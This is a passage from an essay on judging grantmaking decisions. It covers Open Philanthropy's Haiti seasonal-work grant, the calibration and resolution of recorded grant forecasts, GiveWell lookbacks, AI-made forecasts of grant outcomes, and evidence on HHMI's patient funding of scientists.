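As an example of a lesson, Davis cites a grant to Protect the People, an organisation that helped Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. The record is unusually full because Open Philanthropy published its reasoning before and after the result.

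Open Philanthropy had already tried the idea once. In 2014 it gave about $1.49 million for a pilot that was meant to bring 100 workers, and only 14 came. *Protect the People*, its February 2016 write-up of the second attempt, said the shortfall was possibly due to "bad luck more than fundamental problems in the program design". The write-up also disclosed that the second and larger payment for the pilot, just over $1 million, had been conditional on finding employers for 100 workers. Open Philanthropy paid it although the condition hadn't been met, because several employers had asked for workers and it thought the workers would probably follow.

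The new grant was for $550,000. Protect the People projected around 150 workers in 2016, but Open Philanthropy saw a 50% chance of fewer than 75. It wrote that it would be unlikely to renew the grant if the number fell below 75, and would probably renew it if the number exceeded 150. It also listed risks, including employers pulling out and the US embassy refusing visas. During the pilot, the embassy had rejected all 27 applicants for one employer.

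In the end 58 workers came. Open Philanthropy's *October 2017 Update on Protect the People Grant* (2017) called the original decision reasonable and the result unsurprising. But fewer American farms wanted Haitian workers than Open Philanthropy had expected, and regulatory problems had kept out another 112 workers the programme had already selected. These obstacles made a lasting flow of workers seem less likely to Open Philanthropy, so it ended its support with a final $50,000.

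This reasoning is sensible, because one failure over visas could be bad luck, but a second for much the same reason is evidence about the programme. Still, the forecast is a weaker defence than it looks. Open Philanthropy had written that the workers' income in 2016 probably wouldn't justify the cost. It justified the grant by the hope of a lasting flow of perhaps 500 workers a year, worth $25 million in extra income over ten years. It called this "relatively unlikely" without giving a probability, so readers can check its 50% forecast about visas but not its judgement on the question that mattered most. If the lasting flow were worth $25 million, a chance of about 2.2% would cover the $550,000 cost, before allowing for Haitians taking jobs that other poor migrants would have had.

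Later events made it tempting to judge the decision to stop by its results. In the summer of 2017, Open Philanthropy learned that two farms from the programme had obtained 59 visas for Haitians without its help. It acknowledged that it might have stopped too soon, or that the farms might no longer have needed the programme. Then in January 2018 the Department of Homeland Security removed Haiti from the list of countries eligible for the visas, allowing only case-by-case exceptions. In its Federal Register notice (2018), the department cited extremely high rates of visa refusal and a history of fraud and overstaying.

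So stopping looked premature in 2017 and shrewd in 2018, though the decision and the reasons for it hadn't changed since September 2016. Haiti's removal was also partly foreseeable. The 2016 write-up mentioned that Haiti had lost its eligibility once before, and said the hoped-for gains depended on Haiti keeping its access. A reviewer could fairly ask why the listed risks didn't include another loss of eligibility.

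### If every failure is only bad luck

An obvious objection is that the 2018 scheme still allows the old excuse, "we expected most to fail". A disappointing grant normally counts only as a negative update, lessons are meant to be rare, and the staff decide for themselves when they have learned one. A funder could therefore avoid ever admitting a mistake, which would keep it from learning from its mistakes.

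Open Philanthropy's early attempts to check its own impact don't fully separate bad decisions from bad luck. It had planned an internal team to give a partly independent assessment of its grants. In *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky reported one major case study finished, several smaller ones under way and no repeatable process yet, in a year with 311 grants. The case studies covered grants that had plausibly had a significant impact, which is a reasonable way to find hits but not bad decisions.

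Long odds excuse a failure only if the bet was good when the funder made it. Failing to ask an obvious question is a mistake whether or not the project succeeds. Judging the decision therefore requires evidence of what the funder thought at the time, and memory is not reliable evidence. In a 1975 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, which Baron and Hershey describe, people who knew how a story ended gave that ending a higher probability than people who didn't, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know the ending. A grantmaker looking back at a failure could similarly misremember having had doubts all along.

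The funder therefore has to write its reasons down before the result is known. A useful record would contain:

- the result that would justify the grant, with a probability attached
- the best arguments against the grant
- what the grantmaker checked, and what there was no time to check
- the other uses of the money that the grantmaker considered
- what would count as a surprise, and so as a possible lesson.

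The case for a grant doesn't have to persuade the public. Open Philanthropy worried that staff would avoid good but complicated grants if they had to defend each one to outsiders, so it had them write an internal case first and left the public version to other people. It still wanted readers to understand the main pros and cons, the key premises, the process, and how they could reach a firm view of their own.

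Someone other than the grantmaker should then read the record, preferably before learning how the grant turned out. Baron and Hershey recommend judging a decision from the decision maker's point of view, but they found that knowing about the bias isn't enough to remove it. Hiding the result is more reliable, but it often isn't possible in a small field, where everyone already knows which projects failed.

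Funders can tell whether a grantmaker who wrote "10%" should have written "5%" only by scoring a large number of forecasts against what happened. An honest record and a blind reviewer aren't enough.

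## Predictions recorded before the result

Open Philanthropy has collected thousands of forecasts like these. According to *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), the internal case that staff write for a grant has an optional section for predictions, each of which should have a probability, an event and a date. Grantmakers gave one grantee a 70% chance of having staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018. They put the chance of a COVID-19 human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, at 20% by July 2022. The grantmaker marks each prediction true, false or "not assessed" when the grant comes up for renewal or after the date has passed.

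Numerical predictions are more precise than phrases like "seems likely", which could mean 55% or 90%. Unlike prose, they also let the funder check hundreds of judgements together.

### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated if things forecast at 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A forecaster can do this while knowing almost nothing. Suppose a grantmaker sets one milestone for each of ten grants and knows that grantees usually reach about half their milestones. If the grantmaker forecasts 50% for every milestone and five are reached, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But they don't help the grantmaker choose between the grants, because they are all the same.

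A second grantmaker gives five of the milestones an 80% chance and the other five a 20% chance. Four of the first group and one of the second come true. This grantmaker is also perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts separate most of the successes from most of the failures. Resolution measures how well forecasts do this.

The Brier score takes account of both. It is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the results:

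Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. The first grantmaker is off by 0.5 every time and scores 0.25. The second is off by 0.2 on eight milestones and by 0.8 on two, and scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16.

The score splits into three parts:

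Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + b(1 − b)

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often events with that forecast happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and b, the share of all the events that happened. Base uncertainty is the score someone would get by forecasting b every time. Both grantmakers have zero miscalibration and a base uncertainty of 0.25. The first has zero resolution and the second has a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

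### Open Philanthropy's 2,850 predictions

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.250. Prieto's *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), a set of workshop slides, gives the breakdown:

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

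Miscalibration was tiny, so even perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.213. Almost exactly half of the events happened, which put the base uncertainty at 0.250. Resolution was 0.037 out of a possible 0.250, only slightly better than guessing. A forecaster would get the same resolution by sorting events into two equal piles, one in which 69% came true and one in which 31% did.

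Open Philanthropy also published the counts behind these figures:

| Forecast | Came true | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 of 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 10 of 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 20 of 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 24 of 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 69 of 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 64 of 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 86 of 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 65 of 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 34 of 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 5 of 8 | 63% |

Forecasts between 50% and 80% gave very little information, because events that staff thought 75% likely happened barely more often than events they thought 55% likely. The three rows in that range cover 324 of the 743 predictions.

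The last row is the worst, with events that staff considered almost certain happening only slightly more than half the time. It contains just eight predictions, but if each event had a 90% chance of happening, three or more would have failed to happen only about 4% of the time. Other rows show signs of milder overconfidence. After a reader of Open Philanthropy's forum post pointed out that several rows erred in the same direction, someone replied with a straight line fitted to the ten points. Its slope had a 95% confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.996, where 1 would mean no overconfidence.

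The score is an imperfect measure of how well Open Philanthropy can tell a good grant from a poor one. Some milestones are easier than others, even within one grant, so part of the 0.037 comes from knowing that hiring an analyst is easier than changing a law. The figure therefore overstates how well staff can tell grants apart. On the other hand, staff make these predictions about grants they want to fund, so the score leaves out any skill they have at weeding out hopeless applications.

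Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the organisation's internal guide to forecasting, has a plausible explanation for the low resolution. People can become calibrated by reflecting on how little they know, but resolution takes research into each question. Most of these forecasts took seconds or minutes. Prieto was unsure whether more effort would be worthwhile, given grantmakers' other work.

Calibration is also easier to correct after the forecasts are made. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a statistical correction improved AI forecasters' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. A correction of this kind could have improved Open Philanthropy's score by at most 0.004, so to do much better, it would have to know more about its grants.

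For comparison, untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, scored 0.21, and the combined forecasts on the public platform Metaculus averaged 0.150. Those forecasters answered different questions and could revise their answers, so the comparison is loose. Open Philanthropy's accuracy did not seem to be improving, and the organisation does not appear to have published a later round.

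### GiveWell and late projects

GiveWell mainly recommends grants in global health, where it can usually draw on trials and surveys, so its forecasts should be easier than those of a typical funder of long shots. GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reviews 198 forecasts with results, out of 660 that its researchers made between 2021 and 2023. Events they thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than forecast, and events they thought likely somewhat less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened.

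GiveWell found that both it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. As a result, it couldn't score some of its forecasts when they came due. In January 2022 it gave a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but by then it had too little new data to update the estimate. A review of the forecasts scored so far may therefore leave out many late projects.

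People who run projects are often much worse at this. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) collected forecasts from the leaders of 740 new trials about their own trials. For the 536 trials whose planned finishing date had passed, the leaders had put the chance of finishing on time at 72% on average, but only 13% of the trials did. Their Brier score was 0.52, about twice as bad as always saying 50%. Using the historical rate for similar trials would have scored 0.14. Only 17% of the leaders invited took part, but the gap is too large to ignore. A funder that copies a grantee's timetable into its own forecast will probably be too optimistic as well.

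The same leaders were too optimistic overall but had some idea of which trials were more promising. Their forecasts of whether a trial would succeed on its main measure had a Brier score of 0.25, no better than forecasting 50% for every trial. Yet when a successful trial and an unsuccessful one are picked at random, the successful one had the higher forecast about 76% of the time. A funder could therefore compare grantees' forecasts with each other and ignore their absolute level.

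GiveWell planned to repeat its review every year but does not appear to have published another. It has since turned to "lookbacks", which compare the benefit it expected from a grant with its best estimate two or three years later. GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* covers two grants in Nigeria. A $17 million grant for vaccination incentives averted an estimated 7,900 deaths, against 4,300 expected. A vitamin A grant averted about 450 deaths, against 2,200 expected. Unlike most milestone forecasts, these comparisons concern outcomes, but the later figures are also estimates. GiveWell corrected the vaccination figures within two weeks of publishing them.

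### Who asks the questions and who marks the answers

At Open Philanthropy, the same person usually chooses the question, makes the forecast and decides whether it came true. This can make their forecasting look better than it is even if they are honest, because they may pick questions with fairly predictable answers or read an ambiguous result generously. Some predictions depend on the forecaster's later opinion, such as an 80% chance "that we will want to renew" a grant.

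Some indirect evidence suggests that staff choose easier questions. Their long-range forecasts were about as accurate as their short-range ones, although the distant future should be harder to predict. Prieto suggests that staff avoid long-range questions that look hopeless. Another problem is that 45% of the 1,345 predictions that had come due had no true-or-false mark, because staff either hadn't scored them yet or couldn't. Staff were waiting to score many of these until the grant came up for renewal, so the unscored predictions were not a random sample.

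Outside scorers would help, but Prieto says they are hard to use because much of the information is confidential, the questions require detailed knowledge of the grant, and grantees may resent more people asking them for data. GiveWell has at least put some of its questions on Metaculus so that outsiders can make their own forecasts.

GiveWell's experience with chlorine dispensers shows why the source of the data matters too. It had given about $65 million to a charity that installs dispensers where people collect drinking water, and expected roughly half of the people to use them. GiveWell staff explain in a public webinar, *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), that a separate study in Kenya found much less chlorine in use than the charity's routine monitoring had suggested. After further surveys, GiveWell concluded that the number of people using the dispensers was only about a third of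 its estimate. If it had checked its forecast against the charity's figures alone, the forecast would have looked much more accurate than it was.

Even an honest, independent score may measure the wrong thing. A grantee can hire two researchers and publish three papers on schedule without helping to solve the problem. The Brier score gives each prediction equal weight, so a forecast about hiring counts as much as one about a vaccine. Prieto was "very scared" of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim at it. If Open Philanthropy rewarded good scores, its staff could improve theirs by choosing questions with more predictable answers.

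### A 2% chance of a huge success

Suppose a grantmaker gives each of 50 projects a 2% chance of a huge success. As with hit rates, 50 failures in a row would prove little about whether that estimate was right, and the Brier score barely helps. When the true rate is 2%, always forecasting 2% scores 0.0196 on average and always forecasting 0% scores 0.0200. A forecaster who always said 0% would never fund a long shot, yet would get almost the same score. Both forecasters also look far more accurate than Open Philanthropy's staff, because giving rare events a low probability is enough to score well.

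Testing whether forecast probabilities are accurate takes a very large record. By the method used earlier for hit rates, telling a true rate of 2% from one of 1% requires about 800 independent forecasts, and that difference doubles the expected value of every grant. Open Philanthropy had only 44 scored predictions at or below 10%. These averaged 6%, and five of them (11%) came true. But even if 6% were exactly right, five or more would come true about 12% of the time, so we can't tell from this record whether its staff underrate unlikely events.

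A project's expected value also depends on how large its benefit would be if it succeeded. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that skill at yes-or-no forecasts need not lead to good results when payoffs are heavy-tailed. A forecast that a project's benefit will exceed some threshold K does not measure how far above K it might go. Suppose the benefits above K follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^−α. The average benefit, given that it exceeds K, is then K × α ÷ (α − 1), which is 2K for a project with α = 2 and 11K for one with α = 1.1. If both projects have a 2% chance of passing the threshold, a perfect yes-or-no forecaster would rate them the same, but that chance contributes 0.04K to the expected value of the first and 0.22K to that of the second.

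Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting tournaments, and his colleagues had argued that such probabilities can still tell us something about extreme outcomes. *The Probability Conflation* (2023) rejects this because a probability can't go above 1, while a payoff may have no practical limit. I think Tetlock's side has a point that is useful to funders. If a grant can't do harm, a 2% chance of a benefit of at least K is worth at least 0.02K, however far the benefit might exceed K. When that minimum covers the cost, the funder needs good reason to believe the 2% but doesn't need to know how large the benefit could be.

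A funder can get some evidence for a long-shot estimate by breaking it into steps. A 2% chance might consist of a 50% chance that a method works in the laboratory, a 40% chance that it then works at full scale, and a 10% chance that it then changes the field. Within a few years the funder can score many forecasts about the first two steps. The 10% remains mostly a guess, and if the right figure is 5%, the overall chance is 1%.

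Funders can also ask reviewers to forecast how valuable a project would be if it succeeded. Stephan and Franzoni had proposed that reviewers estimate a finding's value and its probability separately, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Predicting Progress* reports a small pilot in autumn 2023. Twenty experts each reviewed one of five life sciences proposals. For each of two milestones, they forecast the chance of success and the scientific and social impact if it succeeded. To make the impact forecasts checkable, they had to predict the scores that a similar but independent panel would give some years after the project succeeded. That panel could also be wrong, especially about work whose importance takes decades to appear, but its scores would give the funder something to compare with the original forecasts.

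Reviewers in the pilot noticed that researchers could technically meet some of the milestones without achieving what was intended. This is a serious problem for long shots, because a project with a 2% chance of producing an important result can have a 40% chance of meeting a loosely worded milestone with an unimportant one.

### Forecasts by AI systems

Grantmakers who can spare only a few minutes for a forecast could have an AI system make it. *Funding the Frontier* (2025) trained a model on past grants to predict which recent ones would lead to patents. Its training data had equal numbers of grants with and without patents. This can help a model learn the difference, but it also makes patents look far more common than they are. Unless someone corrects for that, the model's probabilities will be much too high, even if it ranks the grants well.

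AI research offers quicker feedback because many experiments end with a benchmark score. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two ideas would perform better. Leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even when they could search for relevant papers. By May 2026, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had trained small models on past comparisons, and these beat much larger general-purpose ones. So training can give a model some ability to tell better research ideas from worse ones. But a prediction about which of two methods will do better on a known benchmark is much easier to score than one about whether an unusual line of research will ever matter.

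FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* comes closer to a donor's problem. The company, which sells an AI forecasting tool, took 18 AI safety proposals that were open in July 2026 and made forecasts for three sizes of donation to each. The whole exercise cost $57. The general question was whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. FutureSearch then wrote a specific version for each proposal. Five of the 18 show the range:

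| Project | Full donation | Chance without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| GPAI Policy Lab | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% |
| Transluce | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
| AI Safety Camp | $50,000 | 16% | 26% |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |

The last two columns are meant to show what the donation would cause. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a post by a FutureSearch employee, explains that a donor's gift is usually evidence that a project looked promising, so funded projects may do better even if the money changes nothing. The tool is designed to correct for this and to allow for other donors stepping in. It sensibly predicts that, after the merger and the new money that came with it, another $589,000 would make little difference to Timaeus. Open Philanthropy's ordinary milestone forecasts don't estimate what a donation would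 cause.

Each project will receive only one level of funding, so nobody will be able to score the forecasts for the other levels or the predicted difference between levels, which matters most to a donor.

The chosen outcomes are also imperfect. FutureSearch acknowledges that it uses uptake as a stand-in for impact. Transluce makes tools for examining AI systems, and the forecast for it depends on whether two leading AI companies or government institutes document using the tools in official evaluations. According to FutureSearch, many such organizations already use them privately, and the main obstacle is getting them to say so in public. The low probability therefore reflects how companies write their reports more than how good the tools are.

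FutureSearch also gave three of the proposals to Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which wants to develop ways to prove how an AI model was trained, Claude put the chance of success without the donation at 28%, against FutureSearch's 11%. Claude had found some favourable evidence that FutureSearch's forecaster missed. For ControlAI, a campaign group, Claude accepted the group's own count of its supporters and gave an estimate of 55%, against FutureSearch's 39%. FutureSearch reports that its forecaster beats such agents across thousands of other questions, which is a reason to give its figures more weight.

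The deadline for these 18 forecasts is the end of 2028, and each result will be weak evidence for either forecaster. If the GPAI Policy Lab succeeds without the donation, the odds will shift by about 2.5 to 1 towards Claude's figure, and if it fails without it, they will shift by only about 1.2 to 1 towards FutureSearch's.

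## Tolerance of early failure: the HHMI investigators

If a funder decides too soon whether to renew a grant, scientists have good reason to choose work that will look successful by then. HHMI is the best-known funder that tries to avoid this by tolerating early failure, and people who want other funders to be more patient usually cite its investigators as evidence.

### Manso's theory

The economist Gustavo Manso made the theoretical case for patience in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). In his model, a person works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. The person can use a conventional method, whose chance of success is known, or a new method, whose chance is unknown. The new method looks worse at first, but a single success would make it look better than the conventional one.

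Say the conventional method works half the time. The new method is equally likely to be one that works 90% of the time or one that never works, so its first try has a 45% chance of success. A scientist who always uses the conventional method can expect one success in two periods. One who explores will try the new method first, keep it if it succeeds and go back to the conventional method if it fails. That scientist can expect:

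0.45 + (0.45 × 0.9) + (0.55 × 0.5) = 1.13 successes

So exploring is the better plan, even though it makes failure more likely in the first period.

The difficulty is that whoever is paying sees only the results and not the method. In this example, the results have these probabilities:

| First period, second period | Conventional method | Exploring |
|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 25% | 40.5% |
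| Success, failure | 25% | 4.5% |
| Failure, success | 25% | 27.5% |
| Failure, failure | 25% | 27.5% |

A bonus for succeeding in the first period would encourage people to use the conventional method, which succeeds more often at that stage. Manso's ideal contract instead rewards two successes in a row, which are the best evidence of exploring. It pays nothing for a success followed by a failure, the typical record of someone who stuck with the conventional method. A person who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

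If the new method is much more likely than the conventional one to fail at first, an early failure can be better evidence that someone tried it than two successes would be. The cheapest contract may then pay people for failing. That payment alone would reward even people who did no work, so the contract must also reward later success.

Manso also shows that the payer has to commit to the arrangement in advance. A series of short contracts always costs more than one long contract, and sometimes no series of short contracts can motivate anyone to explore. People who explore also need prompt feedback. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also makes the conventional method more attractive.

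This is quite different from giving people money and not evaluating them. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, compared the two approaches in a laboratory experiment. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. A letter from the previous manager recommended a recipe and a spot in the business district, where there was little room for improvement. The best location was near the school, but it required a different recipe and a lower price. The researchers varied only how they paid people:

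| Payment | Share who found the best location |
|---|---|
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after 10 periods if profits are too low | 45% |
| The same threat, with compensation if the game ends early | 65% |
| A fixed wage | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 40% |

People on a fixed wage explored a lot, but only 55% of them kept careful records of what they tried, compared with 82% of those paid for late profits. Delayed evaluation therefore worked better than immediate evaluation or none. However, Ederer and Manso designed the game so that exploring would be worthwhile, so a funder can't infer from their results how often it is worthwhile in science.

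### How HHMI and NIH treat failure

HHMI describes its approach as "people, not projects". The scientists it appoints can change direction freely, whereas an R01 applicant asks NIH to fund a particular plan. In the 1990s an HHMI appointment lasted five years. According to Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*, HHMI later lengthened the first term to seven years.

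According to José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, HHMI renews more than 80% of its investigators, and the median investigator keeps the position for 16 years. Investigators have to spend 75% of their time on research. If HHMI doesn't renew an appointment, it phases out support over two years, whereas an R01 grant's funding ends at once if its renewal is unsuccessful.

HHMI's investigators regard their first review as rather lax, with reviewers more interested in whether they have started risky new projects than in what they have achieved. Economists who studied the programme confirmed that performance matters much more in the second review. A scientist appointed in 1993 therefore had about ten years before poor results became a serious threat, which is close to what Manso's theory recommends.

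HHMI appointments and R01 grants differ less in the length of a single term than in what happens at renewal. The economists described the typical R01 as lasting three years, but Ricón points out that their data went back to 1960, and that R01s this short were already uncommon by 2011.

### Hits, flops and new topics

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. They followed both groups until 2006.

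The HHMI scientists were already more successful than the prize winners when HHMI chose them, so the economists adjusted the comparison in two ways. They first built a model of who gets appointed, based partly on interviews with senior HHMI staff. It used each scientist's gender, degree, career age, type of laboratory and R01 funding, and how many high-impact papers listed them last, the usual place for the head of a laboratory. The model estimated each scientist's probability of appointment, called a propensity score, and the economists gave more weight to prize winners with higher scores.

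The second adjustment, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed after the appointments. If one group had always published ten more papers than the other, that constant gap would not affect the result.

Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's total number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less, adjusting for age, than any they had published before the appointment.

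Their topics also changed. HHMI investigators used newer keywords than the prize winners, and their keywords changed more after the appointment. A wider range of journals cited their work. Some of these effects are tiny. Ricón notes that the keywords were newer by about 0.027 years, or ten days, and that one of the statistical methods found no significant difference.

The 96% figure is an increase in the number of highly cited papers, though people sometimes misreport it as an increase in a scientist's chance of a breakthrough. It also depends heavily on the method. Another version of difference-in-differences, which is less vulnerable to bias if the groups were already following different trends, gave an increase of 43%, which would still be a large effect for a change in funding rules.

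Azoulay and colleagues think HHMI's skill at choosing people explains the flops less easily than the hits. If HHMI merely picked better scientists, they should have more hits but no more flops than before, whereas scientists who take more risks should have more of both.

But the 35% is an increase in the number of flops, and the total number of papers rose by 39%. The share of papers that flopped therefore hardly changed (1.35/1.39 = 0.97). A laboratory that used extra money to publish 39% more papers of the same kind would also have 39% more flops, without taking any more risk. The share of papers in the top 1% did rise, by about 41%. These calculations are rough because they combine separate estimates, but the results look more like a general improvement than a series of bolder bets.

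### Did HHMI make them better or choose them well?

Ricón's main objection is that HHMI may have chosen people who were going to do better anyway. The table shows how many papers the average HHMI investigator had for each paper by the average prize winner, before any adjustment:

| Papers | Before appointment | Over the whole career |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| Top 5% by citations | 1.76 | 2.05 |
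| Top 1% by citations | 2.28 | 2.65 |

The groups were already very different before HHMI funding began, and most of the gap between them existed by then. The career totals include papers from before the funding, so they understate the later change.

The adjustments can only correct for differences that appear in the data. HHMI's judges interview candidates and know their work, while the economists' model explained just 16% of the variation in who was appointed. Ricón compares this to choosing fund managers by their past returns. Some managers with excellent records are skilled, but others have been lucky and will soon fall back towards the average.

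The resulting error could be large. Imagine 200 scientists who have each published ten top papers in the past five years. Half are very able and will each publish ten more in the next five years, while the rest were lucky and will each publish four. A committee meets them all and picks 100, of whom 80 are from the able half. Even if the award has no effect, the winners will publish 880 top papers and the others 520. An economist who matched the two groups perfectly on past publications would conclude that the award had raised output by 69%.

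The real data show a hint of this. The control group's number of top papers declined after the appointment date, and Ricón notes that Azoulay and colleagues don't explain why.

Azoulay and colleagues anticipated the objection. They reply that the two groups were well matched before the appointments on the novelty of their topics and the range of journals that cited them. The prize winners had also impressed similar panels, often with some of the same judges. And adventurous researchers couldn't put themselves forward for HHMI, because at the time universities nominated candidates and had very few places. Ricón answers that universities know what HHMI likes and would nominate such people themselves. The earlier prize panels also had less of each scientist's work to go on. Azoulay and colleagues concede that they can't rule out judges who are good at spotting future stars.

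Even if the appointments caused the improvement, patience might not be the reason. HHMI investigators also get a lot of money, about $1 million a year by Ricón's estimate. Some of it replaced other grants, since the investigators had 1.35 times as much NIH funding as the prize winners before appointment, but only 0.82 times as much over their whole careers. Without each laboratory's full budget, it's impossible to say how many of the extra papers were due to the money.

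Good students may also prefer HHMI laboratories. MIT News reports that HHMI scientists trained an average of 1.13 people who went on to win early-career prizes, compared with 0.24 for the comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues think that adventurous young researchers probably sought out these laboratories. If so, part of the improvement came from better staff who would otherwise have worked in other laboratories.

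Prestige is a weaker explanation. In a separate study, Azoulay and co-authors looked at citations to papers that scientists had published before HHMI appointed them. An appointment can't improve a paper that already exists, so any jump in its citations must come from the author's new status. They found a small, brief increase, larger for scientists of relatively low status. The increase is too small to explain a doubling of top papers, though prestige could still help an investigator recruit people or win other grants.

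An early version of the HHMI study also compared the investigators with 92 scientists who held MERIT awards, which NIH gave to highly promising projects. The HHMI group published about as many papers in the top 5% as the MERIT group, and 50% more in the top 1%. This makes it less likely that the HHMI group did better only because it was compared with weaker scientists, but HHMI's judges could still have chosen better than NIH's.

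Franzoni and Veugelers note that HHMI doesn't require preliminary results, another difference from ordinary grants that might explain the findings. The HHMI study is therefore good evidence that HHMI's approach as a whole, including its choice of people, is associated with exceptional work, but much weaker evidence for any one part of that approach.

Azoulay told MIT News that the paper doesn't imply NIH should turn itself into HHMI, that the right mix of exploratory and conventional research is an "outstanding question", and that the study was "the first word on the topic, not the last". According to Ricón, he also doubts that the model would scale well. HHMI has about 250 investigators. In the years of the study, its judges looked for people who already had a major paper without their former supervisor's name on it, a record that a funder of newcomers can't rely on.

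### Other awards for people

NIH's version of the HHMI programme, the Director's Pioneer Award, supports scientists for five years based on their record and a broad outline of their ideas. Ricón summarises an evaluation that compared the 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 with HHMI investigators, unsuccessful finalists, similar R01 grantees and R01 grantees picked at random. The evaluators counted citations and asked 94 experts to rate 1,923 of the scientists' best papers.

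Pioneers and HHMI investigators did about equally well overall, followed by the finalists, the similar R01 grantees and the randomly chosen ones. In the expert ratings, a Pioneer near the bottom quarter of the group scored about as well as a similar R01 grantee near the top quarter. But the finalists had slightly weaker records than the Pioneers before the award, so selection could still explain some of the difference between them.

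The award looks worse per dollar. It cost about twice as much as an average R01, and the evaluators calculated that the same money spent on randomly chosen R01s would have produced about twice as many papers. Most of these hypothetical portfolios also had more total citations. A funder of long shots would rather know how many exceptional papers each portfolio produced per dollar, but Ricón found no such figure in the evaluation.

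The Pioneers' results nevertheless cast doubt on whether HHMI's long funding period is essential. The Pioneers had a firm five-year limit and less money, yet the experts rated their work only somewhat below that of HHMI investigators, who could expect support for more than a decade. Either five years is long enough to get most of the benefit, or both programmes succeed in large part because of the people they choose.

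A much larger NIH programme makes it a little easier to separate the effects of freedom and money. NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences began funding the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award, or MIRA, in 2016. Jon Lorsch, then speaking for the institute, describes it in the National Academies' *Experimental Approaches to Improving Research Funding Programs* (2024). MIRA grants last five years, against an average of four for R01s, and applicants no longer have to list specific goals. More than 80% are renewed, about twice the R01 rate. In return, a scientist can hold only one grant from the institute, and established scientists who had been receiving more than $400,000 a year from it had their funding cut by 12% on average.

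After six years, MIRA scientists had slightly more citations, adjusted for field, than similar R01 grantees. So much freedom apparently didn't make them less productive, as some people had feared, even though many of them had less money. The programme had also grown to about half the size of the institute's R01 pool, so this kind of support can work beyond a tiny elite. But Lorsch acknowledges that MIRA changed many things at once and that six years is too soon to judge the science. Average citations would also miss most of the benefit if it came from a few great discoveries.

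The HHMI study did not settle whether ordinary NIH review penalizes risk. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025), the source of the lower renewal rates for risky R01 grants mentioned earlier, examined 103,164 grant cycles from 1980 to 2015. On each of four measures of risk, the riskiest tenth of grants were renewed less often than the safest tenth. The gap ranged from 4 percentage points, when scientists studied what few others did, to 11.1 points, for grants whose papers disrupted earlier work. Grants for more novel work were renewed more often, so reviewers seem to dislike risk rather than new ideas.

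Some of that penalty may be justified, because risky projects can also be bad ones. If reviewers applied the same standard to everyone, the risky grants they renewed should do about as well afterwards as the safe ones. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that patents cited papers from the renewed risky grants more often than papers from the renewed safe ones, which suggests that risky grants had to meet a higher standard. But they had no data on who applied for renewal, so some scientists with risky projects may not have applied.

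Longer or freer funding doesn't always lead to bolder work. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a 2025 study of European Research Council grants by Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, who found no sign that winning one made established scientists' research more novel. Winning did make a difference for early-career scientists, but partly because rejected applicants turned to safer work. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) describes a Japanese comparison between competitive grants and the block funding that institutions distribute internally. Competitive grants were associated with work that was more novel among high-status scientists but less novel among low-status ones. Scientists with the most to lose from a failure may therefore benefit most from security.

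Research on tenure is consistent with this. Franzoni and Veugelers cite work from 2017 and 2025 showing that academics move further from their earlier research and produce more novel work after they get a permanent job.

### How long to wait

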